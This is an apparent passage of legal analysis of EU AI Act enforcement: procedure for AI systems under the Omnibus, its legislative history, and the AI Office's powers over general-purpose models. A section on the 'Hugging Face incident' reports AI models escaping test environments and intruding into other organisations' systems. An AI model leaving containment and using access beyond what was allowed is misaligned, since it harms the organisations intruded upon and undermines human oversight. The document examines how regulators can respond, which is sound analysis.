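The European Commission already uses such an arrangement in cases about AI models. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually read the documents without redactions, but are not allowed to share what they learn. The company receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. The final rules for AI systems may differ.

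In Emma's case, the company's outside lawyer could read the competitor's statement but could not show the confidential parts to Emma's product manager. The company could object that this weakens its defence, because the product manager may be best able to spot a technical mistake. Outside experts can partly solve the problem, but they need time to learn how the product works, and a start-up may struggle to pay for them.

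The Commission justifies the equivalent rules on models by saying it must balance the right to see the file against business secrecy. Outside advisers can also start reading before thousands of pages have been redacted, which shortens the case. This seems a reasonable compromise for Emma, where most of the important evidence comes from the company's own records. It would be less fair in a case that depended on a competitor's technical data.

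The draft also limits what the parties can negotiate under "negotiated disclosure". If only outside advisers may read the full file, the parties can still discuss which advisers and which documents, but not whether an employee may see the full file.

### How long the AI Office has

Article 75c gives the AI Office five years to find infringements and impose penalties. The period starts on the day of the infringement or, if the infringement continues or is repeated, on the day it stops. A separate five-year period for enforcing a decision starts when the decision becomes final.

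The Omnibus left the Commission to specify when an interruption restarts the limitation period. Rijo reports that under the October draft, any of six investigative steps would restart it, up to a maximum of ten years. In competition law, requests for information, inspections and the opening of proceedings all restart the period, and the draft probably includes similar steps.

Suppose Emma ran without a notice until 30 June 2027, and that a request for information is one of the six steps. The dates could then develop as follows:

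| Event | Last date for a fine |
|---|---|
| The infringement ends on 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2032 |
| The AI Office requests information on 1 March 2030 | 1 March 2035 |
| The AI Office requests more information on 1 March 2034 | 30 June 2037, because of the ten-year maximum |

The last request would otherwise have extended the period to 2039. The example assumes that the ten years run from the end of the infringement, as they do in competition law.

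A company could object that this makes the five-year limit easy to avoid, because one letter can restart it. Ten years is also a long time in AI. By 2037, the company might have replaced both Emma and the model behind it several times, and the staff who designed the opening screen may have left, making it harder to explain what happened.

If the period could not be interrupted, however, a company could gain from delaying its answers until time ran out. A maximum of double the basic period is also usual in EU competition law and under the Digital Services Act. The Commission justified time limits for model cases by the need for legal certainty, and a fixed maximum provides some. The objection is strongest where the AI Office sends a letter mainly to gain time. The draft would be fairer if only steps that advanced an investigation restarted the period.

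### The consultation and the state of the draft

The Commission accepted comments on the draft until 9 November 2026. The Future of Life Institute supported the rules on limitation periods and access to the file, which it considers useful for effective enforcement and legal certainty. It also asked for equal procedural treatment when time limits are set and for better protection of informants. The request on informants partly conflicts with companies' interest in wider access to the file. A former employee who reveals the February test has reason to want fewer people to read the statement, while the company wants its own staff to check it.

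According to Rijo, the Commission planned to adopt the regulation in the last quarter of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December. The text can still change, because the October version contains only the preliminary views of the Commission's staff.

A delay to the regulation would have little effect on the time limits at first. The AI Office's powers date from August 2026, so the earliest five-year period cannot end before August 2031. The rules on evidence are more urgent, because the AI Office will need them as soon as it sends its first preliminary findings. If it sent them before the regulation was in place, it would have to agree the terms of access with the company, or impose them, relying on Article 75d alone.

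## How Parliament and governments changed the Commission's proposal

The Commission's Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 contained little of the procedure in Emma's case. It would have given the Commission exclusive competence over certain AI systems and the right to write most of the enforcement rules later. The Parliament and the Council accepted the exclusive competence but narrowed it, and put most of the rules into the law itself.

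### What the Commission proposed

The new Article 75(1) in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) made the AI Office the only supervisor of systems whose provider had also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems in very large platforms and search engines. The only exception was for systems related to products under Annex I.

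The AI Office was to have all the powers of a national market surveillance authority, but the proposal left open how it would use them. A new paragraph required the Commission to adopt an implementing act defining the Office's enforcement powers and procedures, including its power to impose fines. Representatives of the member states usually vote on such an act, but the Parliament cannot veto it.

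The proposal capped fines at the Act's normal maximums and gave providers the basic procedural rights in the Market Surveillance Regulation, such as the right to be heard. But it did not specify when officials would need a judge's permission to search the Amsterdam office of Emma's maker, whether commitments could end the case, or how long the company would remain at risk of a fine. The Commission would have set these rules itself and then applied them.

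One argument for this approach is that an implementing act is quicker to change than a law, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. The Commission also uses an implementing act in its cases about AI models, but there the 2024 Act itself contains the main powers and the fines, and the implementing act only adds procedural detail.

The approach was also legally doubtful, because the EU treaties require the legislators to decide the essential elements of a law themselves. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court of Justice annulled rules on the surveillance of sea borders that the Council had adopted as an implementing measure, partly because they gave border guards powers that could seriously interfere with fundamental rights. A power to search a company's offices raises a similar question. The legislators probably had the treaty rule in mind. The Council's *Proposal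 for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the text negotiators agreed in May, includes a recital on the need to specify "certain essential elements" of the AI Office's powers.

The Commission carried out no impact assessment. It described its amendments as technical and argued that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. This reasoning is hard to accept for Article 75, because within six months the legislators had chosen different options on corporate groups, exceptions and procedure.

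### The case for a single supervisor

The Commission mainly argued that its proposal was consistent with its existing supervision of general-purpose models and the largest platforms. A fault in an AI assistant often begins in the underlying model, and a single supervisor can trace it there without asking another authority for documents. The Commission also said that member states would save money because they would no longer have to supervise these systems.

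Companies had pressed for simpler rules. The Commission received 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025 and 513 to a further call for evidence that autumn, and 106 small and medium-sized companies answered a separate survey. The Commission reported that respondents broadly supported more coherent rules and lower compliance costs, but that there was some disagreement about more specific measures. These consultations also covered data and cybersecurity law, so the response totals are weak evidence of whether respondents wanted the AI Office to supervise AI systems.

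Companies that make their own models had the most to gain. Most small companies build on someone else's model and stay under national supervision.

### What the data protection authorities asked for

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, they agreed that supervision of these AI systems would benefit from centralisation. Their main concern was that national authorities might be unable to act if the AI Office chose not to. The table compares their requests with the text agreed in May.

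| What the EDPB and EDPS wanted | Result |
|---|---|
| A guarantee that national authorities can act if the AI Office does not | No, but they can ask it to act and must receive an answer within four months |
| A clear definition of which types of general-purpose models bring a system under the AI Office | No |
| An exception for EU institutions' systems in Article 75 itself | Only in a recital |
| Prompt answers to bodies that protect fundamental rights | Yes |
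| Protection for data protection authorities' independence and existing powers | Yes |
| A rule that market surveillance authorities only pass on these bodies' requests, without judging whether they are necessary | No |
| Continued registration of Annex III systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Yes, with less information |

The EDPB and EDPS had an especially strong case against the Commission's proposal to abolish registration for exempt systems. Supervisors use the register to find systems that providers may have misclassified. Using the Commission's own figures, the EDPB and EDPS calculated that abolition would save at most 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total.

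The missing exception for EU institutions could matter if the Commission trained a general-purpose model and built a drafting assistant on it for its officials. Under a literal reading of Article 75(1)(a), the AI Office would be the assistant's only supervisor, so the Commission would supervise itself. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked the legislators to prevent any overlap with the EDPS's independent supervision.

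The EDPS should still prevail, because Article 74(9) makes it the supervisor of EU institutions and the recital confirms this. But the opposite view has some support, because the legislators wrote four other exceptions into Article 75 and left this one out. The recital's exclusion of systems "used by" EU institutions is also too broad. If it covered ordinary commercial products, the AI Office would lose authority over ChatGPT as soon as one EU official used it at work. The sensible reading is that the EDPS supervises the institution's use of ChatGPT and the AI Office supervises OpenAI.

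### What governments changed

Governments negotiated in the Council under the presidency of Cyprus, which drafted a series of compromise texts. The first required the AI Office to open proceedings when it reasonably suspected a breach. The second made this optional, as Agence Europe reported, and it remains optional in the final law.

There are good reasons to let the AI Office decide whether to open a case. If it had to open one on every reasonable suspicion, it could not concentrate on the most harmful products, and a company could face formal proceedings over a minor fault that a phone call would fix. The Commission has similar discretion in competition cases.

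In competition law, however, a national authority can often take a case that the Commission declines, which it cannot do here. Governments also weakened their own position against the AI Office by removing the duty to open proceedings, which would have given them a definite obligation to enforce in court. The right to a reasoned answer within four months only partly compensates for this.

The second compromise also introduced simple requests for information and detailed rules on inspections. According to Agence Europe, the AI Office might lose some freedom in exchange for a firmer basis for its investigations. This fairly describes the inspection rules, which explicitly set out the Office's powers and the limits that protect companies.

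#### Exceptions for national supervisors

The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the views of 21 governments, which had eight days from 18 February to respond. It also reproduces the draft recital on the AI Office's role, which by then excluded critical infrastructure as well as Annex I products from that role. Exceptions for the administration of justice and for certain police, border and financial systems were not in that recital but were in the text that negotiators agreed in May.

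The case for these exceptions is clearest for a gas network. The national energy authority knows the pipelines, the operators and the emergency plans, and the government is accountable to the public if homes go without heating. The AI Office knows more about language models, but a model is only one part of a system that shuts off the gas. The Commission had accepted this reasoning for medical devices and other regulated products, which made it hard to reject for infrastructure.

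In Ireland's comments, its communications regulator, ComReg, read the new draft to mean that national authorities would supervise AI in critical infrastructure, even if one company had made both the model and the system. ComReg pointed out that the next sentence of the recital repeated only the exception for products, and it suggested wording that would also cover critical infrastructure. The negotiators later replaced the passage with a general reference to exceptions.

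Other Irish requests failed. Ireland wanted a definition of "financial institution", perhaps as a list of the relevant laws, but the agreed text does not include one. It also wanted the register of exempt systems to show the countries where each system is available. The legislators deleted that entry, so a national authority may have to find out for itself whether a system is on its market.

The argument for national control was weaker in countries that had not appointed an authority, and some governments defended the role of national supervisors while asking for more time to appoint them. Germany had suggested either more time to set up national supervision or a pause before the Commission took late governments to court, and Ireland asked the Council to consider this. The agreed text did not extend the deadline.

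### The central bank's warning about conflicting advice

The European Central Bank (2026) was concerned that a bank could receive conflicting instructions from its banking supervisor and the authority that enforces the AI Act. Its opinion, adopted on 13 March and published by the EU on 15 April, did not discuss the AI Office.

Many banks use internal models to calculate how much capital they need, and EU banking law requires those models to play an essential role in lending decisions. The models are therefore closely linked to the bank's credit-scoring system, which is high-risk under the AI Act. The AI authority might tell a bank to stop using applicants' postcodes because they disadvantage some ethnic groups, and the banking supervisor might then object that the bank's forecasts of unpaid loans have become less accurate. The bank may be unable to satisfy both authorities, especially if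 they examine the models a year apart.

The central bank asked for an explicit right to share information about banks with the authorities that enforce the AI Act. Under Article 74(7), it mainly receives information from those authorities. The central bank acknowledged that sharing information would not fully solve the problem, because banking rules and the AI Act can conflict. It also wanted the law to exclude simple statistical methods, such as logistic regression, from the high-risk rules on credit scoring when a bank uses them on their own, because their results are easy to explain.

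The legislators changed neither Article 74 nor the credit-scoring entry in Annex III. Under the Commission's proposal, the AI Office would have supervised a bank under the AI Act if the bank built its scoring system on its own general-purpose model. Because of the exception for financial institutions, however, such a bank now normally deals with the national financial supervisor, which already knows the bank. The European Central Bank did not ask for this exception, although its concerns support it.

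### Parliament's position and the agreement

The Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, after its internal market and civil liberties committees had worked on them jointly. Both the Parliament and the Council wanted Article 75 to cover corporate groups as well as single providers, and the law uses the Council's wording.

The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and other civil society groups, delivered its opinion on 18 March, while the text could still be changed. Negotiators reached agreement on 6 May, and the governments' representatives confirmed it a week later. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional authorities, delivered its opinion on 7 May, too late to influence the deal.

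The European Parliament's resolution of 16 June 2026, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, replaced Parliament's March amendments with the agreed text. The Council approved the same text, and the law entered into force on 27 July.

| | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of model and system | Same provider | Same provider or same undertaking |
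| Exceptions for such systems | One | Four |
| Businesses that use the system | Not mentioned | National supervision, unless they belong to the provider's undertaking |
| Enforcement procedure | Later implementing act | Mostly in Articles 75a to 75d |
| Concerns of national authorities | General duty to cooperate | Right to a reasoned answer within four months |
| Assessment of certain high-risk systems before sale | The Commission, which could use notified bodies | Notified bodies, on the Commission's behalf |
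| AI Office's resources | No provision in the Act | Must be adequate, subject to the EU budget |

The change to assessments before sale reduces the Commission's conflict of roles, because it can no longer test a biometric system itself.

The legislators had little time before 2 August 2026, the original date for the high-risk rules, and the final text shows signs of haste. In the text agreed in May, the national authorities' duty to assist the AI Office was in paragraph 1a of Article 75. The final version moved the duty to paragraph 1b but did not update the reference to it in paragraph 2a, which explains the error a German authority would find when making a request.

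The unclear reference to Article 74(6) in the exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions was already in the May text, so it did not arise when lawyers edited and renumbered the articles. This makes it harder to treat as a clerical error that the EU can correct without a new vote.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had mainly gained time. Her criticism is that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. This is persuasive for those requirements, since the legislators postponed most of them without rewriting them, but it does not apply to supervision, where the Omnibus replaced one short paragraph with a full enforcement procedure.

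### Is the AI Office independent enough?

Under Article 70 of the AI Act, national authorities must use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. Articles 75 to 75d contain no such requirement for the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission also proposes AI laws, promotes the use of AI in European industry, and negotiates trade agreements with the United States, where many of the largest model makers are based.

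If the AI Office had strong evidence against an American company's AI assistant in 2028, while the Commission was negotiating tariffs with the United States, the company might suspect the Commission of using the case as leverage. The assistant's users might instead suspect that the Commission would drop the case to get a deal.

The Commission can answer that the EU treaties already forbid its members to take instructions from governments. It has also enforced competition law against powerful companies for decades while making industrial policy. National authorities are not always better protected, because Article 70 concerns how they use their powers and does not require them to be separate from a ministry. Data protection authorities must meet a stricter standard. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice held that they must be free from outside influence, including the state's.

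The EDPB and EDPS raised the issue of independence in relation to EU institutions' own systems and the powers of data protection authorities. They did not argue that the AI Office was generally unfit to supervise companies.

The final text gives the American company rights of defence and review by the EU courts, which protect it well against an unfair fine. Users have no similar protection if the AI Office declines the case, and the Office can do so without publishing its refusal. The objection about independence is therefore much stronger when the AI Office fails to act than when it punishes a company.

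The Council's first compromise included a duty to open proceedings, which would have reduced this risk. A duty to publish refusals would also reduce it, and would be the simplest improvement, since the AI Office must already give its reasons to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. A separate agency would go further, but it would take years to set up, and the Court of Justice limits how much discretion the legislators can give to an agency.

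### Does centralisation prevent conflicting interpretations?

For a company with its own model and assistant, centralisation does largely prevent them, because the company has only one supervisor under the Act.

Authorities can still interpret the same rule differently for competing products. Suppose the AI Office decides that Emma must show a notice before the first message. A Spanish company offers an almost identical companion built on a licensed model, and the Spanish authority accepts a label on the companion's profile page. Article 75 does not oblige the Spanish authority to follow the AI Office. The Commission can issue guidelines, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board can encourage a common approach. The legislators also added a recital urging authorities to avoid inconsistent interpretations, but the recital provides no procedure for resolving such inconsistencies.

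Only the Court of Justice can make a binding ruling to settle such a difference, and the cases would reach it by different routes. Emma's maker would start in the EU's General Court. The Spanish company would start in a Spanish court, which could refer a question to the Court of Justice. It could take several years for both companies to get the same answer.

The Commission's version would have avoided some of these divisions. It gave the AI Office competence over the system without distinguishing between the provider and the businesses using it. Read literally, this meant the Office would have supervised every hotel, school and insurer that used ChatGPT at work. All of them would have been subject to the same interpretation of the rules, but the Office could hardly have checked them all. The legislators sensibly left most of these businesses to national authorities, although two authorities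 may now examine the same assistant.

Each exception can also cause disputes about what it covers, but removing it would not necessarily simplify supervision. Without the exception, the gas network's operator would have to deal with both the AI Office and the national energy authority about the same system, because the energy authority would still regulate the network under other laws. The exception allows one national authority to examine both the AI and the network, if the government gives it both tasks.

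More seriously, Article 75 lacks a procedure for deciding which authority is competent. If the AI Office and a national authority both claim a case, they can discuss it in the Board, but the Board cannot decide. A company that expects to lose on the substance has a reason to argue that the wrong authority investigated it. If the EU courts agreed, they would annul the AI Office's decision, and a national authority would have to start its own investigation years after the events.

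## The AI Office's first months of enforcement and its powers over models

The original AI Act already made the Commission the only supervisor of general-purpose models, so there are no disputes over which authority supervises them. The Commission's powers over model makers are in Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 of that Act. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Omnibus did not affect these powers. The Commission has been able to use them since 2 August 2026, the same day its new powers over AI systems took effect. Nearly all public information about the AI Office's enforcement since then concerns models.

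### Two sets of powers with one starting date

| | Models | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence, and deployers in the same undertaking |
| Legal basis | Articles 88 to 94 and 101; Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Articles 75 to 75d, from the Omnibus |
| Access | Documents and the model itself, including its weights | Documents, the system and business premises |
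| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 7%, 3% or 1% of turnover, or a fixed amount, depending on the breach |
| Daily penalties | None in Article 101 | Up to 5% of average daily turnover or income |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 21 days | At least 10 working days |
| Interim measures | Yes, under the Implementing Regulation | No separate provision |
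| Binding commitments | For models with systemic risk | In any investigation |

Press reports often mix up the fines for AI systems with the fines for models. Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, described the duties of companies that make the most capable models and then gave a range of fines that reached 7% of turnover. The 7% maximum applies to prohibited practices, which concern AI systems. A company that breaks the rules on models can be fined up to 3% of turnover, which would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

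Article 101's maximum fine of 3% also applies to a model maker that refuses information or blocks an evaluation. Christoph mistakenly gives a maximum of 1% for these breaches. The maximum fine for misleading the AI Office about a model is therefore three times the maximum for misleading it about a chatbot. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, points out that refusing to cooperate "is finable on its own", even if the model complies with the Act.

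The AI Office's powers over models, unlike its powers over systems, do not include entering a company's offices. It could search OpenAI's offices in a case about ChatGPT, for example, but not in a case that concerned only the model behind it.

### From a request for documents to a recall

The AI Office has three main powers over model makers, which Christoph describes as an escalating sequence:

- **Requests for information (Article 91).** The Office can demand technical documentation, test results and anything else it needs to assess compliance.
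- **Evaluations (Article 92).** It can test the model itself if the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts.
- **Measures (Article 93).** It can require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The EU spent months seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. Since August, the Commission has been able to order such access and fine a company that refuses.

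The same article describes a power to evaluate models before their release in the EU, but no provision makes companies wait for an evaluation before releasing a model.

The general power to order compliance in Article 93 refers to the duties on documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but not to the additional duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated grounds for concern. Even if a laboratory's containment of its models were plainly inadequate, the Office might therefore have to evaluate the model before it could order better containment. It could shorten the process by accepting binding commitments from the company.

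### Access to the inside of a model

Article 92 mentions programming interfaces and source code but leaves most details of access to an implementing act. The European Commission adopted that act, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August. Under Article 2, the Commission can demand access to:

- the model's weights
- its source code
- the infrastructure that hosts it
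- internal access of the kind the company's own employees have
- the state of the system while it runs, which officials may inspect and modify.

Employee-level access is only an example, and the Commission can require broader access. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards, so a laboratory would worry about the security of a copy kept on the Commission's computers. The regulation does not require the laboratory to hand over a copy. Officials could work with the weights on the laboratory's own machines, which would be safer and probably good enough for most tests.

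The Commission's reading that Article 92 covers weights is more convincing than the alternative, because the article also covers "further appropriate technical means and tools" and a language model's source code reveals little about its behaviour without the weights. A laboratory might still argue that the Commission went too far, since the article does not mention weights.

The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs of what the Commission's evaluators do, because a company that could see the test questions could train the model to do well on them. But the company then loses a security record while outsiders have unusually deep access. The regulation allows the restriction only as far as is necessary for the evaluation.

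#### Who may do the testing

The Commission can use outside experts for an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the Scientific Panel, which has 60 members. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with a model maker in at least the previous 12 months. A company that doubts an expert's independence can submit reasoned objections.

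These rules are more detailed than those for experts on AI systems, but they still leave room for judgement. The Commission must consider an expert's recent contract with a laboratory, but it does not have to exclude the expert because of it. Automatic exclusion could rule out many of the people best able to do the work. Christoph considers the pool of qualified evaluators even smaller than the AI Office's own staff.

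### Keeping a model off the market

A full case could take years, but Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the EU market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. It could use this power if, for example, a company were about to release a model that can disable hospital networks and early evidence suggested that the company had never assessed this risk.

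The company would probably challenge the legal basis for a temporary ban. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission restrict or recall a model, but the Act does not expressly provide for interim measures. The Implementing Regulation relies mainly on two provisions under which the Commission sets detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A temporary ban seems to go beyond those arrangements, so the company could invoke the treaty rule that legislators must decide the essential elements of a law themselves. The Commission could answer that the power to restrict a model already exists and that the regulation only covers its urgent use. That answer is reasonable for a model already on sale, but weaker for one the company has not yet released.

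Article 5(3) allows interim measures "before opening proceedings" but oddly does not mention later stages. If new evidence of danger appeared a month after proceedings opened, the Commission might have to rely on Article 93 instead.

### Answering the Commission's findings

A model maker has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. It can ask for more time, but must give reasons before the deadline passes. Its answer may not exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence.

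If a company that builds on someone else's model makes a complaint that leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing the proceedings without a fine. Article 75c does not give the same right to people who complain about an AI system, such as a chatbot.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, as with AI systems. Any step in its investigation or proceedings, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts that period. The total cannot exceed ten years, the same maximum that the Commission plans for AI systems. The Implementing Regulation's rules on time limits also mention periodic penalty payments, but Article 101 provides only for fines. An implementing act cannot create a new penalty, so these words probably have no effect.

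### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models left the company's test environment and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests.

The AI Act sets different rules for a model, a product built on it and a business that uses the product. The table shows how these rules apply to a hypothetical coding agent that runs on one of the OpenAI models.

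| Company | Supervisor | Relevant duties now |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as maker of the model | AI Office, under the model rules | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model (Article 55) |
| OpenAI, as maker of a coding agent | AI Office, under Articles 75 to 75d | Transparency and AI literacy |
| Another company that builds an agent on the model | National authority | Transparency and AI literacy |
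| A Dutch logistics firm that uses either agent | Dutch authority | AI literacy |

The rules on models are the only ones in the table aimed at intrusions. The Act also sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for AI systems, but only for high-risk ones, and a coding agent is not normally high-risk. If an agent entered a supplier's network while working for the logistics firm, the Dutch authority could check whether the firm had supported its staff's AI literacy, but that would do little to help the supplier. Criminal, data protection and cybersecurity law would matter more.

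The incident happened during a test, not in a product that OpenAI had supplied to customers. The software that ran the test may have met the definition of an AI system, but OpenAI had probably not put it into service in the EU. The AI Office would therefore have to treat the incident as a case about models.

#### Does the Act cover a test?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have therefore questioned whether the AI Office can act on the summer's incidents. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that term refers to a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so an escape from a laboratory does not fit it well.

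Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support because it requires companies to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Article 52 also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before release.

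Much may depend on which models were involved. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that one of the two was OpenAI's flagship model, Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market at the time, OpenAI had Article 55 duties for it, and an exemption for pre-release activities would give the company little protection. The lawyers' objection is stronger for an unreleased model.

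The timing also complicates any fine, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents before 2 August, when model makers' duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine breaches. A fine for conduct in July could conflict with the general ban on retroactive penalties. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company's risk assessment or containment was still inadequate after 2 August. For any fine, Article 101 also requires it to show that the company acted at least negligently.

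#### How the Commission found out

According to Foo, Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. If the Commission had first learned of the intrusion from OpenAI's public announcement, that would have been an embarrassing failure of the Act's reporting system.

It is unclear whether the companies had to report the intrusion. The duty to report covers only "serious incidents", and an intrusion on a platform's servers may not meet the Act's definition.

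The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies in Europe, complained instead that Europe's response to the intrusion "has been silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That fairly described the public response in the first days. The more lasting problem is that the Commission depended on the two companies to tell it what had happened. One possible remedy is the secure whistleblower tool that the Commission has launched for people who work with providers of models and systems.

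### Requests for information since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model makers on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests that week in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

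Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name these developers, and said the Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them. Questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

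Before August, Christoph had contrasted two approaches the Office could take. It could question every company that had signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance, or wait for a specific failure. The Office took a middle course, choosing companies whose models carried the greatest risk and companies with visible gaps in their paperwork. In its guidelines, it also warns companies outside the code to expect more requests. Soares reports that Meta has not signed the code, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI have.

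Mätzler reports that each document was titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91, unlike Article 75a, a company must answer even a simple request. In practice, the Commission still seems to proceed in two steps. Euractiv reports that it can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and that the company risks a fine if it does not answer that one either. But Article 101 does not require a second request before a fine, so a model maker would be unwise to ignore the first.

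#### Questions about the incidents

Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

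In October, the Commission formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the cyberattacks (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Euronews reporting described in Constantin. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission.

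By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more details. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. Effects in the EU matter legally because the duties in Article 55 concern systemic risks "at Union level". An intrusion that harmed only American organisations would be harder to bring under those duties, although it could still be evidence of a wider danger.

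#### Has a formal investigation begun?

In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as already investigating the two companies. Stanciuc reports that the Commission was still preparing formal investigations in early December and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

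These accounts are compatible, because the AI Office can investigate before it formally opens proceedings. The formal opening begins the procedure that can lead to a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to answer any findings at that point, because the Commission would not yet have written any.

### No known case under Article 75a

By 6 December 2026, the AI Office had not announced any formal step under Article 75a. The requests in August and October concerned models, and the Commission's investigation of Grok falls under the Digital Services Act.

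One explanation is that the Office has had few rules to enforce against AI systems, some of them only since 2 December. The Office may also have opened an investigation without announcing it. Anyone can use its online complaint tool to report a provider whose AI system the Office supervises.

There has been no public case, so the most contested parts of the Omnibus are untested, including inspections, access to systems and the exceptions for national authorities. Early cases about models will answer only some of the questions about these parts, because model makers face different powers and procedures.

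### Is enforcement too slow?

Before the powers took effect, a group of researchers and civil society organisations sent the Commission a letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident.

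In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to the EU's leaders together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. Uuk reports that they asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

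The objection about self-declaration is the stronger of the two. A request for information gets the AI Office a company's account of its own safety, and the Office can test that account only through an evaluation. No evaluation is publicly known. The complaint about pace is less convincing because Article 92 generally lets the Office evaluate a model's compliance only after the information it has gathered proves insufficient. The Office could move faster if it were investigating a systemic risk, and the summer's incidents might justify such an investigation.

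In September, Regnier answered doubts about the Act's force by saying that it was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". That is true of the requests, which companies must answer, but has yet to be shown for the stronger powers.

The Digital Services Act's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceedings under that law, against X, in December. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act in December 2026 or January 2027, it will have moved at about the same speed. The Commission fined X two years after opening proceedings, so opening these cases early might not lead to a quick decision.

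The Commission also has political reasons for caution. After it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened tariffs. OpenAI and Anthropic are also American. A careful record of requests and replies would help the Commission defend a decision against either company in court, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Commission is being careful or is reluctant to act.

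### Staff and money

In July 2026, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. Its AI safety team had 38 people and its regulation and compliance team had 34. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and Agence Europe had earlier reported that about 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety. The figures of 38, 36 and about 40 probably describe the same group at different times.

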